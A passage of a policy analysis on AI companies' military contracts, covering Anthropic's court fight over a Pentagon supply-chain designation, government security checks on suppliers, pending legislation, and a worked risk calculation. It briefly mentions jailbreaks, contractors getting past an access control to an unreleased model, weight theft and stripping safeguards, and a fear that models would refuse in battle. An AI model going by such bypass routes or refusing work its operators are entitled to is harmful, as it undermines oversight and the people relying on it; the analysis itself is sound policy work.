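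OpenAI's influence could take effect faster because the company can update the filters around its classified service. If the Pentagon is worried about who can change a system during an operation, it should ask OpenAI first. A contract could require the department to approve each change to the filters, or allow it to restore the previous version. It is not public whether OpenAI's contract does either.

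Requiring approval for every change would also slow urgent repairs. If hackers found a way around a filter on Friday night, the supplier might have a fix by midnight but have to wait until Monday for approval. The department could allow changes that block a known attack to take effect immediately and review them afterwards, while requiring approval first for all others.

### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

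Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the majority had read "manipulate" too broadly. The word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in the statute, so she thought Congress meant secret or hostile interference, whereas Anthropic had announced its restrictions and put them in the contract. The argument sounds strong in RedState's summary, and on the text alone it probably is. The majority's best reply is that Congress wrote "any person" rather than "adversary", and that Katsas's court reads doubtful wording in the government's favour when national security is involved.

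The Secretary feared that a model would shut down in battle, and Anthropic feared that one would invent targets. Katsas ended by writing that both fears are serious and that choosing between them is a job for the president and the Secretary of War. That is a fair view of who should choose weapons, but a less convincing reason to accept every claim the Secretary makes about a supplier's software, since the government had already withdrawn one of those claims.

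On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, by the full court if necessary. The company argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a supporting brief. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and the former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice.

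The officials mainly object to the order of events. It is undisputed that Hegseth announced the designation on February 27 and signed the determination four days later. They wrote that a proper review would identify a threat, assess the consequences and consider alternatives before reaching a decision, and they see "conclusion first and justification later" as a sign of a pretext. MeriTalk reports that the signatories served under both parties, though the best-known ones served Democratic presidents.

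They also warned that companies will avoid building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. This is the more worrying effect for security, because filters and refusals also hinder someone using a stolen military account. If a court counts these safeguards as manipulation, a supplier has a legal reason to leave them out.

The government opposed the rehearing request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and courts deny most such requests,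 but the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling make this one more likely than usual to succeed.

If Anthropic won, the Pentagon would still not have to buy Claude. Contractors would gain the most, because they could use Claude in military work without fear of breaching their contracts.

### Allies that rely on an American company

An allied government that uses an American model depends on both the company and the US government. Harris and Cho report that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic responded by switching off both models for every customer, including American ones. The order lasted from June 12 to June 30.

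An ally using either model through Anthropic's service would have lost access for up to 18 days, even though it had done nothing wrong and Anthropic did not want to cut it off. The Pentagon had six months to stop using Claude and still took longer.

NATO is now a heavy user of OpenAI's models. OpenAI reports that it gives NATO's communications agency access to its cybersecurity models to help protect the alliance's networks, and that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month. This figure comes from the seller and probably overstates how much work the models did, because it counts a file's tokens again each time an agent rereads it. Even so, it is too high for NATO to be only trying out the product.

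Dependence on a model means how much harm its sudden loss would cause, not how heavily it is used. Poland's national cyber agency, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik's routers. MikroTik has released fixes, which would stay in place if OpenAI cut Poland off. But the search for more flaws would slow, while attackers would keep searching with other models.

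Ukraine has more at stake. Its Ministry of Digital Transformation uses OpenAI's tools to find and fix weaknesses in civilian infrastructure while Russia attacks it. Losing those tools for two weeks could mean that nobody checks a power station in time. Ukraine would also have little influence over an American decision to restrict the models, and could not quickly replace them with equally good ones.

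Training can also create dependence, because people tend to keep using the tools they learned on. NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia added a course to its 2026 Crossed Swords exercise in which participants built and ran AI agents using OpenAI's tools. Two EU cybersecurity bodies took a safer approach when they reviewed 27 software projects using models from more than one company. They could have finished the review even if one supplier had dropped out.

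Allies could also keep an open model on their own servers as a fallback. It would be noticeably weaker than the top closed models at finding flaws, but it would keep working through an order like the one in June.

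## How governments check a supplier's security

The Pentagon based its case against Anthropic on a four-page memorandum, not on an inspection of the company's computers. It does inspect suppliers in other ways, and an AI company that wants military work usually goes through three checks: clearances for its premises and staff, authorisation of the cloud service that will run the model, and a cybersecurity certification for contractors.

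| Check | What it covers | Who inspects | Does it reach the training systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility and staff clearances | Ownership, managers, secure rooms, employees' backgrounds | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Only if training uses classified data |
| Impact Level authorisation | The cloud service and the people who run it | Outside assessors, then the Defense Information Systems Agency | Only if training happens inside the authorised cloud |
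| Contractor certification (CMMC) | Company systems that hold restricted but unclassified government information | Mostly the company itself, since July 2026 | Only if those systems hold such information |

### Clearances

A company can apply for a facility clearance only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it, which normally happens when there is classified work to do. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, then looks at who owns the company, whether a foreign government or investor could influence it, and whether its senior managers qualify for clearances. If the company will keep classified information on its own premises, the agency also approves the rooms and computers, and returns to inspect them. Employees who need access answer many questions about their finances, foreign contacts and past, and investigators check the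 answers.

Clearance checks are thorough, but they cover only a small part of the company. Suppose an AI company has 5,000 employees and 60 of them hold clearances for a military contract. The other 4,940 may include almost everyone who can copy the model weights. The about 50,000 outside workers on Anthropic's feedback platforms would not have been vetted for clearances either.

The company also can't simply ask the government to vet its researchers, because a person normally gets a clearance only if their job requires classified information, and training a commercial model doesn't.

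### Cloud authorisation

The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, sets the requirements for each Impact Level. A cloud firm writes a security plan, and accredited outside assessors test the service against it, including its encryption, its logs, where its computers are and which employees can administer them. The agency reviews the results. The military office that wants to use the service must then approve its own system.

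An AI company may never go through a government security check itself, because its model can run inside an Amazon or Microsoft cloud that the government has already authorised. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, published in mid-2025, an Anthropic official said the company was working with its cloud partners to meet the Pentagon's strictest rules on handling information.

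The official also said that Anthropic does not share its model weights. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI office, told the same outlet that having the weights would let the government "do a lot more" than access to the model would. For instance, the government could scan them for backdoors if the contract allowed it.

### The contractor certification

Of the government's security checks, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) applies most directly to an AI company's own systems, because it covers the contractor's computers. Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review* (2026) describes three levels. Contractors at Level 1, and some at Level 2, assess themselves. Others at Level 2 were going to need an accredited outside assessor, and the Pentagon's own assessors would assess contractors at Level 3.

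The outside assessments were due to start widely on November 10, 2026. On July 13 the Pentagon suspended them, and on September 3 it told contracting officers to remove them from existing contracts as well, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. Contractors must still follow the underlying federal security standard and report break-ins. National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026) says the Pentagon will rely on self-assessments and a few inspections of its own.

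The Pentagon's reason was cost, and it cited estimates that certification costs a small firm $593,800 with an outside assessor and about $388,600 without one. If the two figures describe similar firms, dropping the assessor saves only about a third, because most of the expense comes from meeting the standard. That saving could still matter to a 30-person machine shop. OpenAI takes in $593,800 in under eight minutes, so it could easily pay for certification, even though certifying a company that size would cost more.

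Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, defended the review by saying "Compliance doesn't equal security", since an assessment shows only how things stood on one day. She is right, but a self-assessment has the same weakness, and the company is judging itself. The risk of a fraud lawsuit gives contractors a reason not to lie to the government about their security, so self-assessments have some value. But an honest one can still be wrong. Anthropic mistakenly believed for almost a year that its biological weapons filters covered its feedback platforms, and an honest self-assessment would have repeated the mistake.

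Even at full strength, CMMC would not have covered most of an AI company. Its requirements apply to the systems that hold the government's information, so a company can keep its Pentagon briefing notes on a small, well-protected group of computers and have only that group assessed. Contractors often do this to save money. The research network that holds the model weights would be outside the assessment.

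### The 2026 defence act

Congress has already told the Pentagon to close this gap. The annual defence authorisation act, which became law on December 18, 2025, requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI and then build it into its procurement rules, so that the framework binds any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the department (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025).

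The framework covers model weights, source code, training data, development methods and the software used to test whether the system can be trusted. It must address insider threats, poisoned data, tampering and theft. For the most capable models, the strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the computers the government uses for intelligence and military command.

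But the rule does not bind anyone yet. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* notes that the act sets no deadline for the framework or the requirements. The Pentagon had to update Congress on its progress by June 16, 2026, and nothing public shows that it has finished the framework. CMMC also began with a defence act, and nearly six years passed before its first phase took effect in November 2025. If the AI framework took as long, it would arrive in late 2031.

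It might go faster, because Congress wants the Pentagon to build on existing programmes where it can. But Congress names CMMC, and the Pentagon has just suspended that programme's independent assessments.

The Pentagon must also weigh the security benefit against slower AI development. Isolating systems slows research, so companies will have a reasonable argument against the measures that slow it most. The definition may also leave a gap, because it covers only systems that the department has acquired and their components. Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" would seem to fall outside it unless an agency bought access, although a thief would want that model most. A company would probably keep acquired and unreleased models on some of the same systems, so rules for the acquired models would partly protect the unreleased ones.

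Two neighbouring sections do less for suppliers' security. Section 1512 covers AI used inside the department. It requires a policy on risks such as poisoned data and jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gives August 31, 2026 as the date for a full report to Congress. Section 6601 requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to Lawfare. This guidance is relevant to suppliers, and the NSA knows a lot about the subject, but companies can ignore it.

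The next defence act is nearly ready. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House version, passed on July 22, would create a programme to track AI incidents and flaws across the defence department. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes a second measure meant to speed up security authorisation for AI models. The Senate committee's version would make the military services use one authorisation process instead of several, which should also save time.

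An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June called for strategies to protect the weights of advanced AI, but it is unclear whether the House adopted it. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Eastland reported on December 4 that negotiators expected to release the final text within days. Neither chamber had passed it.

### The June 2026 executive order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, had 60 days to set up classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking. The results determine which models count as "covered". The agencies also had until August 1 to design a framework that lets developers give the government early access to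 covered models.

Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the framework is voluntary and that the order disclaims any power to license models or approve them in advance. The tests also measure what a model could do to someone else's network, not how hard it would be to steal the model from its owner's network.

Emil Michael said that week that companies had a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" about the weapons potential of their models (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). By August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers called the White House's approach "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). Those measures may include better protection for model weights,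 but the public can't tell.

### Rules outside defence procurement

The binding rules that cover model weights come from general AI laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect the weights of unreleased models. The European Union's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the computers that hold them. The act excludes systems used only for military purposes, but a company that sells the same model to European businesses has to comply for that model.

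Both rules leave developers a lot of discretion. In California, a developer can state in its framework that it doesn't aim to stop state hackers, and it keeps its commitments as long as it follows that framework. "Adequate" can be interpreted in many ways until a regulator or court defines it.

Illinois goes further by requiring audits by independent firms under SB 315. IAPP's *A view from DC* calls this requirement the law's main distinguishing feature. The governor signed the law in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor who can see unredacted documents would at least learn which of Anthropic's ten security controls have known gaps.

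### Bills that would bring in examiners

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026 with four colleagues. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the act would require large developers to write and publish a safety framework that includes cybersecurity for model weights, and to pay for an independent audit every year. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to hire an outside verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time, and each violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

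The auditor would check a company against its own plan, so the strictness of the audit would depend on the minimum requirements, which Commerce would have 180 days to write. If these don't cover state hackers, a company could pass with roughly the protection it has now.

Other bills would have the government do the testing. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wants the NSA to review powerful models before release. He argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He has a point about clearances, since someone testing a company's defences against China should know how China attacks. But his bill, like the executive order, mainly covers what a model can do.

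Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a bill that Anthropic has circulated. Under the bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer. Anthropic deserves credit for asking for inspectors, though it would naturally prefer a law it had drafted, and this one would override some state laws.

U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would require companies that provide the Pentagon with advanced AI to report stolen weights, credible evidence of an attempted theft, poisoned data or a compromised supplier within 72 hours of discovery. They would have seven days to report a serious flaw or a failure of access controls.

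The bill would have covered the contractors who got into Mythos Preview if the Pentagon had still been Anthropic's customer. They took no weights, so the 72-hour rule for theft might not have applied, but they did get past an access control. The bill covers incidents involving any of a supplier's models, including those it doesn't sell to the military. Its weakness is that the clock starts when a company discovers an incident, so it doesn't push companies to look for intruders.

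| Proposal | Who would examine | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Auditors and licensed outside verifiers | In House committees since July 23; Trahan is rewriting it |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer) | The NSA | In House committees since November |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered outside evaluators | Shared privately with members of Congress |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Nobody; suppliers report incidents themselves | In a Senate committee since June 2 |

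Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when this Congress ends in early January and must be reintroduced. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte with a version that overrides only weaker state laws. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, which should help, but they will still need a Republican president's signature. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

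### Faster approval for secret networks

The Pentagon has been shortening its security checks while Congress debates new ones. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*, which carries a Reuters report, says newer suppliers were getting onto secret and top-secret networks in less than three months, down from 18 months or longer. The figures come from companies that benefit from the change, and it isn't clear how the department saved the time. It may have dropped tests, or it may only have reduced the time applications wait for review.

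There is a good case for approving models quickly. If free open models are about three months behind the best closed ones, a model that waits 18 months for approval will be about 15 months behind the free ones when it is approved. Staff don't wait that long. Shanahan told DefenseScoop in 2025 that people in the Pentagon were already using commercial models without permission, which puts military work on company systems that hackers can reach. Quick approval also makes it easier to drop a supplier after a break-in, because a replacement can be ready in weeks.

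Before the pace picked up, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute had already told DefenseScoop that the department had allowed much less time for the 2025 contracts than proper testing and risk assessment usually take. The Pentagon had also recently halved the office that oversees operational testing. Based on published evaluations, Khlaaf thought the four companies' models would probably fail the normal defence thresholds for systems that support critical military work.

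The Pentagon's answer was weak. An official said the department would assess risks during prototyping and was following "risk management practices", but declined to say more. Shanahan, who is much more supportive of military AI than Khlaaf, thought the official should simply have said that the department would test the models closely with the companies.

Khlaaf did not name a threshold or a score, so the claim is hard to check. The intended use also matters a lot, since a model does not need to meet a weapons standard to fill in a travel form. Khlaaf would reply that errors in routine work accumulate and affect decisions. That does happen in offices, but it is more a reason to check important documents than to wait 18 months.

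The department could move quickly on GenAI.mil and more slowly on targeting. Gillibrand's bill takes roughly this approach. For uses such as support for lethal targeting, it would require realistic testing, including against an adversary where feasible, and written approval from an official at least as senior as an under secretary. Three months might be enough to check how a cloud service is set up, but it is probably not enough to find out whether a model will identify the wrong building as a target.

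### What security failures cost Microsoft

Microsoft is the best available example of what happens when a major supplier's security is found to be inadequate, because it has supplied the Pentagon for decades and its security failures have been examined in public.

In 2023, hackers linked to China obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, which show that a user has already logged in. They used the key to forge tokens and read the email of more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, at 22 organisations. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The department found the intrusion in its logs and told Microsoft, which had not noticed it.

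The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major incidents for the US government, reported in April 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the breach and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key, and it had left an inaccurate public explanation uncorrected for months.

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. Americans with clearances, called digital escorts, typed in the engineers' commands. Some escorts lacked the technical skill to tell whether a command was harmful. The systems were at Impact Levels 4 and 5, so they had been through the authorisation process described above. Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts, but ProPublica later found that the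 reviewers had relied on Microsoft's own account of its security, and that a security plan Microsoft had submitted left out the engineers in China.

Microsoft stopped the practice within days. Hegseth sent the company a letter of concern and ordered an outside audit. Microsoft kept its place on a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, which it shares with Amazon, Google and Oracle, and in May 2026 it was one of the eight companies with agreements for classified networks.

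Microsoft's security failures let Chinese hackers read a cabinet secretary's email. They embarrassed the company, but it lost no major defence contract over them. The Pentagon has been much harder on Anthropic, which lost its work there within days of refusing a contract clause.

Microsoft is unusually hard to replace, though. Much of the government uses its software to write, meet and store files, and removing it would take years. The Pentagon moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude in roughly six months. If the Pentagon ever threatened to leave an AI company over poor security, the threat would therefore be more believable than a threat to leave Microsoft.

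The government also got Microsoft to act on security without cancelling any contracts. A month after the board's report, the company tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. The investigation seems to have worked because the board had access to the company and published its findings. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, and nobody has published a comparable examination of OpenAI or Anthropic.

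## Whether to expand, limit or refuse military work

The Pentagon kept Microsoft as a contractor despite serious security failures, so an AI company can't count on the government to say when its defences are too weak for more military work. The company has to judge that itself. People disagree about how large the risks are and whether a company should be the one to judge them.

### Reasons to expand

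AI companies mostly justify military work by pointing to what rival countries are doing. OpenAI wrote in February that the US military "absolutely needs strong AI models" because potential adversaries are building AI into their own systems. Amodei, who refused the Pentagon's terms that same week, agrees that the military needs AI and would supply nearly everything else the Pentagon wanted. In its July 2026 principles for national security work, OpenAI adds that democracies need powerful AI to regulate the technology as well as to defend themselves.

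In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a Stanford podcast from the summer of 2026, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said American models were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. He said the lead would be nearer 18 months if Chinese companies weren't distilling American models. Sasha Baker, his counterpart at OpenAI, guessed the lead was about six months. A lead that short helps soldiers only if they get new models quickly.

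Khlaaf and West reply that the United States has been in an arms race before without giving up its safety limits. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped found modern risk analysis while the country was racing the Soviet Union to build nuclear weapons. He proposed that nuclear power should never be riskier than ordinary life, which meant at most about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and West think that lowering such limits to adopt AI faster could itself put the US military at a disadvantage, because enemies would exploit the weak systems.

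Weak security could also help China directly. War on the Rocks (2025) warned that China might gain a decisive lead in AI through espionage or sabotage, and quoted a description of the leading labs as "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". Transformer made a similar point in August about the labs' failure to fix a flaw that could help Chinese companies copy their models.

Competition with rivals is a good reason for the military to have AI, but a weaker reason for any particular sale. An army that uses AI to schedule helicopter repairs gains something and gives away little if a spy gets in. If a company hurries to build a special version on badly protected computers, a rival could steal it and use it too.

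Another argument is that refusing achieves nothing, because a less careful supplier will take the work. OpenAI came close to making this argument when it claimed to have better safeguards than other labs. Other suppliers did step in quickly after Anthropic refused. The Intercept reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called his company's deal "definitely rushed", and that Google and xAI soon signed follow-up agreements.

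It is much less clear that OpenAI, the replacement, was less careful. Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026) described OpenAI's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons as similar to Anthropic's, and OpenAI named a third limit, on high-stakes automated decisions. On March 2, OpenAI added wording that bars deliberately tracking Americans through purchased personal data, a gap Amodei had complained about four days earlier. Anthropic's refusal may have improved the terms its rival got, although OpenAI also faced much public criticism that weekend and might have changed the wording anyway.

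All of that concerns how the military may use a model. On security, a company that argues a less careful rival would take its place is usually guessing, since it hasn't inspected its rivals' defences and the December ratings put OpenAI and Anthropic at about the same level. Every supplier can also make this argument, and if they all did, none would refuse anything and the Pentagon could set whatever terms it liked. The argument would be convincing from a company that could show, through an outside review, that it was better protected than the company that would replace it.

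A third reason to expand is that the copies of models used for classified work run on isolated networks. OpenAI and Anthropic have both relied on this, and isolation does protect what soldiers type. But The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that the real danger to the United States is the theft of unreleased models, which companies keep on their own computers.

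The last reason is that government work might make a company safer. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, wants the government to share its threat assessments and expertise with AI companies, and The Cipher Brief says these companies can't protect their unreleased models alone.

Neither says that this help has to come with a military contract. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended in August that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the government's AI testing centre agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility. Any company could use the results. Anthropic kept sharing its cryptography findings with the NSA while the Pentagon was excluding it, so the government can evidently work with a company it won't buy from. The briefings on "threats" in the 2025 contracts are meant to help companies develop products for the military, rather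 than to tell them who has broken into their email.

Military contracts help a company's security in one way, by bringing security clearances. Without any classified work, a company might have nobody allowed to hear how Chinese hackers got into a competitor.

### Reasons to hold back

The contract papers that The Intercept obtained are the best evidence that military work makes a company a more valuable target. They show the company receiving military test data and briefings and sending engineers to military commands. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies the military use of AI, told The Intercept that the labs were "far more closely integrated" into defence work than people had understood. A foreign intelligence officer could draw the same conclusion from the papers.

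Spies are already trying to break into AI companies, so a military contract probably adds few attempts, but it gives a successful intruder more sensitive information to steal.

The objection that companies which profit from the work also judge its risks is harder to answer. The 2025 contracts have the companies supply "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", meaning predictions of the dangers their own products might pose. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest. She said such forecasts tend to stress an arms race and speculative threats to human existence, which make the products sound important. In August, Tucker described companies working with the White House on secret safety measures while pitching ideas to keep getting federal contracts.

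Khlaaf and West take their alternative from Starr, who thought that in a democracy an engineer's job ends with estimating a risk, and elected bodies and regulators decide how much of it to accept. OpenAI describes its own role similarly. It says in its principles that it is not a government oversight body, that decisions about force belong to governments that answer to their publics, and that officials with the right access should be able to oversee high-risk uses. Broadband Breakfast reports that the company also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

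In practice OpenAI still decides which projects fit its principles. It compares the process to a court building case law, but it shares its precedents with its own staff, whereas courts usually publish theirs. Caroline Zier, who leads this work, was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense. Someone with that background will understand the customer well but may find it harder to say no to former colleagues.

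Biddle reports that Khlaaf also dislikes the opposite arrangement, in which private companies set limits on a state's conduct of war. The Pentagon wants the product, so it is not a neutral judge of it either. Khlaaf wants an independent assessor, which she told DefenseScoop has always been a core requirement for military systems. Some people in the industry are moving the same way. ProtoThema reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, supports giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems. A contract that rests only on the company's own assessment will always be open to the objection that the company has an interest in the result.

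Khlaaf's other worry is relaxed versions. She told Biddle that a model with "minimal refusal rates" probably has few safeguards or none. Each extra version also needs its own storage, access list, testing and updates. A company that offers one standard and two relaxed versions on three military networks must maintain nine installations and replace them all whenever it releases a new model.

The best reply is that a thief with the weights could remove the safeguards anyway, as Chhabra also pointed out. Stolen accounts and disloyal users remain a danger, but a smaller one if the company gives the relaxed version to 50 specialists instead of a whole command.

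Finally, military commitments are hard to undo. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes how staff gradually adapt their habits to the strengths of the main supplier's model. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but Pentagon figures are consistent with it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that users of GenAI.mil had built hundreds of thousands of AI agents. If there were 200,000 and each took half an hour to retest on a new model, retesting them all would take 50 people a year.

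However, the Pentagon did move most of its classified work off Claude, so switching is possible, even if hard. OpenAI also says it could end its contract if the government broke the terms, and its July principles discuss narrowing or ending a partnership over the partner's misconduct. Neither document mentions stepping back because OpenAI had found an intruder in its own systems. A company that expects to be broken into and its customer should both want a clause that allows this.

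A June memorandum, NSPM-11, directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. A supplier that paused its service after a break-in might reasonably wonder whether the pause would count toward such a pattern.

### An illustrative calculation

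Some of these arguments are about how likely a breach is, and others are about how much harm it would do. A small calculation can separate the two. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

Let p be the yearly chance of a serious breach at the company, H0 the harm a breach would do if the company had no military contract, and H1 the harm the contract adds. Let d be the change in p that the contract causes. Without the contract, the expected harm each year is p × H0. With it, the chance becomes p + d and the harm becomes H0 + H1, so the expected harm is (p + d) × (H0 + H1). The difference between the two is:

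Added expected harm = p × H1 + d × (H0 + H1)

Suppose a company has a 10% chance of a breach that would cause 100 units of harm, and a military contract would add 20 units to the harm of a breach. Without the contract, the expected harm is 0.10 × 100 = 10. If the contract attracts more spies and raises the chance of a breach to 12%, the expected harm rises to 0.12 × 120 = 14.4. If government help instead lowers the chance to 8%, the expected harm falls slightly, to 0.08 × 120 = 9.6.

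The sign depends on d because d applies to everything the company could lose, including the unreleased models and cryptography findings unrelated to the Pentagon. The first term is always positive because the contract adds something to lose. Only an improvement in the company's security can outweigh it, and in this example the improvement has to exceed about 1.7 percentage points.

That threshold depends on what the contract puts at stake.

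| Harm the contract adds (H1) | d = +0.02 | d = 0 | d = −0.02 | Fall in breach risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, such as a standard model on an office network | 2.6 | 0.5 | −1.6 | 0.5 points |
| 20, the example above | 4.4 | 2.0 | −0.4 | 1.7 points |
| 50, such as a special version trained on military data at the company | 8.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 points |

In the bottom row, the same government help no longer pays for the contract.

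Timing also matters because new staff, accounts and connections arrive at the start of a contract, while better security takes longer. If d were +0.02 for two years and −0.02 from then on, the added harm would reach 8.8 units and then fall by 0.4 a year, taking 22 years to offset.

The sum leaves out benefits. If the work did 10 units of good a year, by protecting soldiers or finding flaws before an enemy did, an added harm of 4.4 would be worth accepting. The sum also leaves out most tampering, because someone can damage military operations by poisoning public training data without breaching the company.

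It also leaves out which supplier would step in. Suppose the company refuses and a rival with a 15% yearly chance of a breach takes the contract, with d at +0.02 and the other numbers unchanged. The rival's added harm is 3 + 2.4 = 5.4, so refusing increases harm by one unit. If the rival's chance is 5%, its added harm is 3.4, and refusing reduces harm by one unit. In both cases, the company still has its original expected harm of 10, which is more than any figure in the table.

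Nobody outside the companies knows p, and probably nobody inside does either. The calculation still helps show what an argument has left out. For example, "we're already a target" is a claim that d is small, but H1 could still be large.

### Options between yes and no

A company can accept some of the work the Pentagon asks for and refuse the rest. The table compares six ways of limiting the work against the five routes of harm.

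| Option | Leaks | Tampering | Theft | Weaker safeguards | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand only at a verified security level | Fewer through the company | Harder for intruders; poisoned web text remains | Harder | Open | Open, and worse if few companies qualify |
| Unclassified or defensive work only | Fewer secrets at risk | Open | Fewer special versions; the main model is still exposed | Mostly closed for office work; open for cyber work | Smaller stakes |
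| No relaxed versions | Open | Open | Open | Partly closed | Open |
| Several suppliers | Worse, unless each holds different information | A fallback exists, but there are more models to check | Open | Open | Mostly closed |
| Open models run by the military | Closed at the developer | Open | Only the military's adapted version is worth stealing | The military's own job | Mostly closed |
| Separate military models | Closed at commercial companies | Web route can close; insiders remain | Moves to the new builder | The military's own job | Moves to the new builder |

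### Tying new work to verified security

A December 2025 Washington Post opinion article, reposted by The Greek Courier (2025), argued that the federal government should push AI labs towards defences that can withstand attacks by sophisticated states. It suggested, among other things, making security a formal condition of federal AI purchases. The Pentagon has done this before with ordinary contractors. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* notes that the security standard NIST SP 800-171 began as guidance for protecting unclassified government information and is now a contractual requirement.

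A standard for model weights could develop the same way. IFP's guidelines would supply the text, and its government prototype would show how much time researchers lose to isolation, a figure no company has published. NSPM-11 is one possible place for the requirement, because Crowell & Moring expects its "assurance" pillar to turn into contract terms.

The security condition could be stricter for more sensitive work. An outside assessor might have to confirm that a company meets SL3 before it receives military test data or briefings, and SL4 before it keeps a model trained on military data on its own premises. The company could supply a standard model that helps with travel forms under the current rules. The assessor would have to examine the research systems that hold the weights, which the existing contractor certification doesn't cover.

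Of the six options, only this one is designed to make d negative. If meeting the condition cut the yearly chance of a breach in the example from 10% to 5%, the added harm would be 2 − 6 = −4. That reduction can be attributed to the contract only if the company would not have made the improvements anyway, and Anthropic was already planning some of them.

Companies may not want to accept slower research in return for military contracts. These contracts are a tiny part of their revenue, so a strict condition could lead them to drop the work. The Pentagon would then have fewer suppliers or start granting waivers.

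Waivers are a general weakness of regulation by contract, which Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls flexible but "profoundly inadequate". A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and the buyer can waive its own terms when it needs the product badly enough. The Pentagon's suspension of outside assessments for ordinary contractors shows how quickly that can happen. A legal requirement would be harder to waive and would also cover companies that don't sell to the military.

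### Limiting the kind of work

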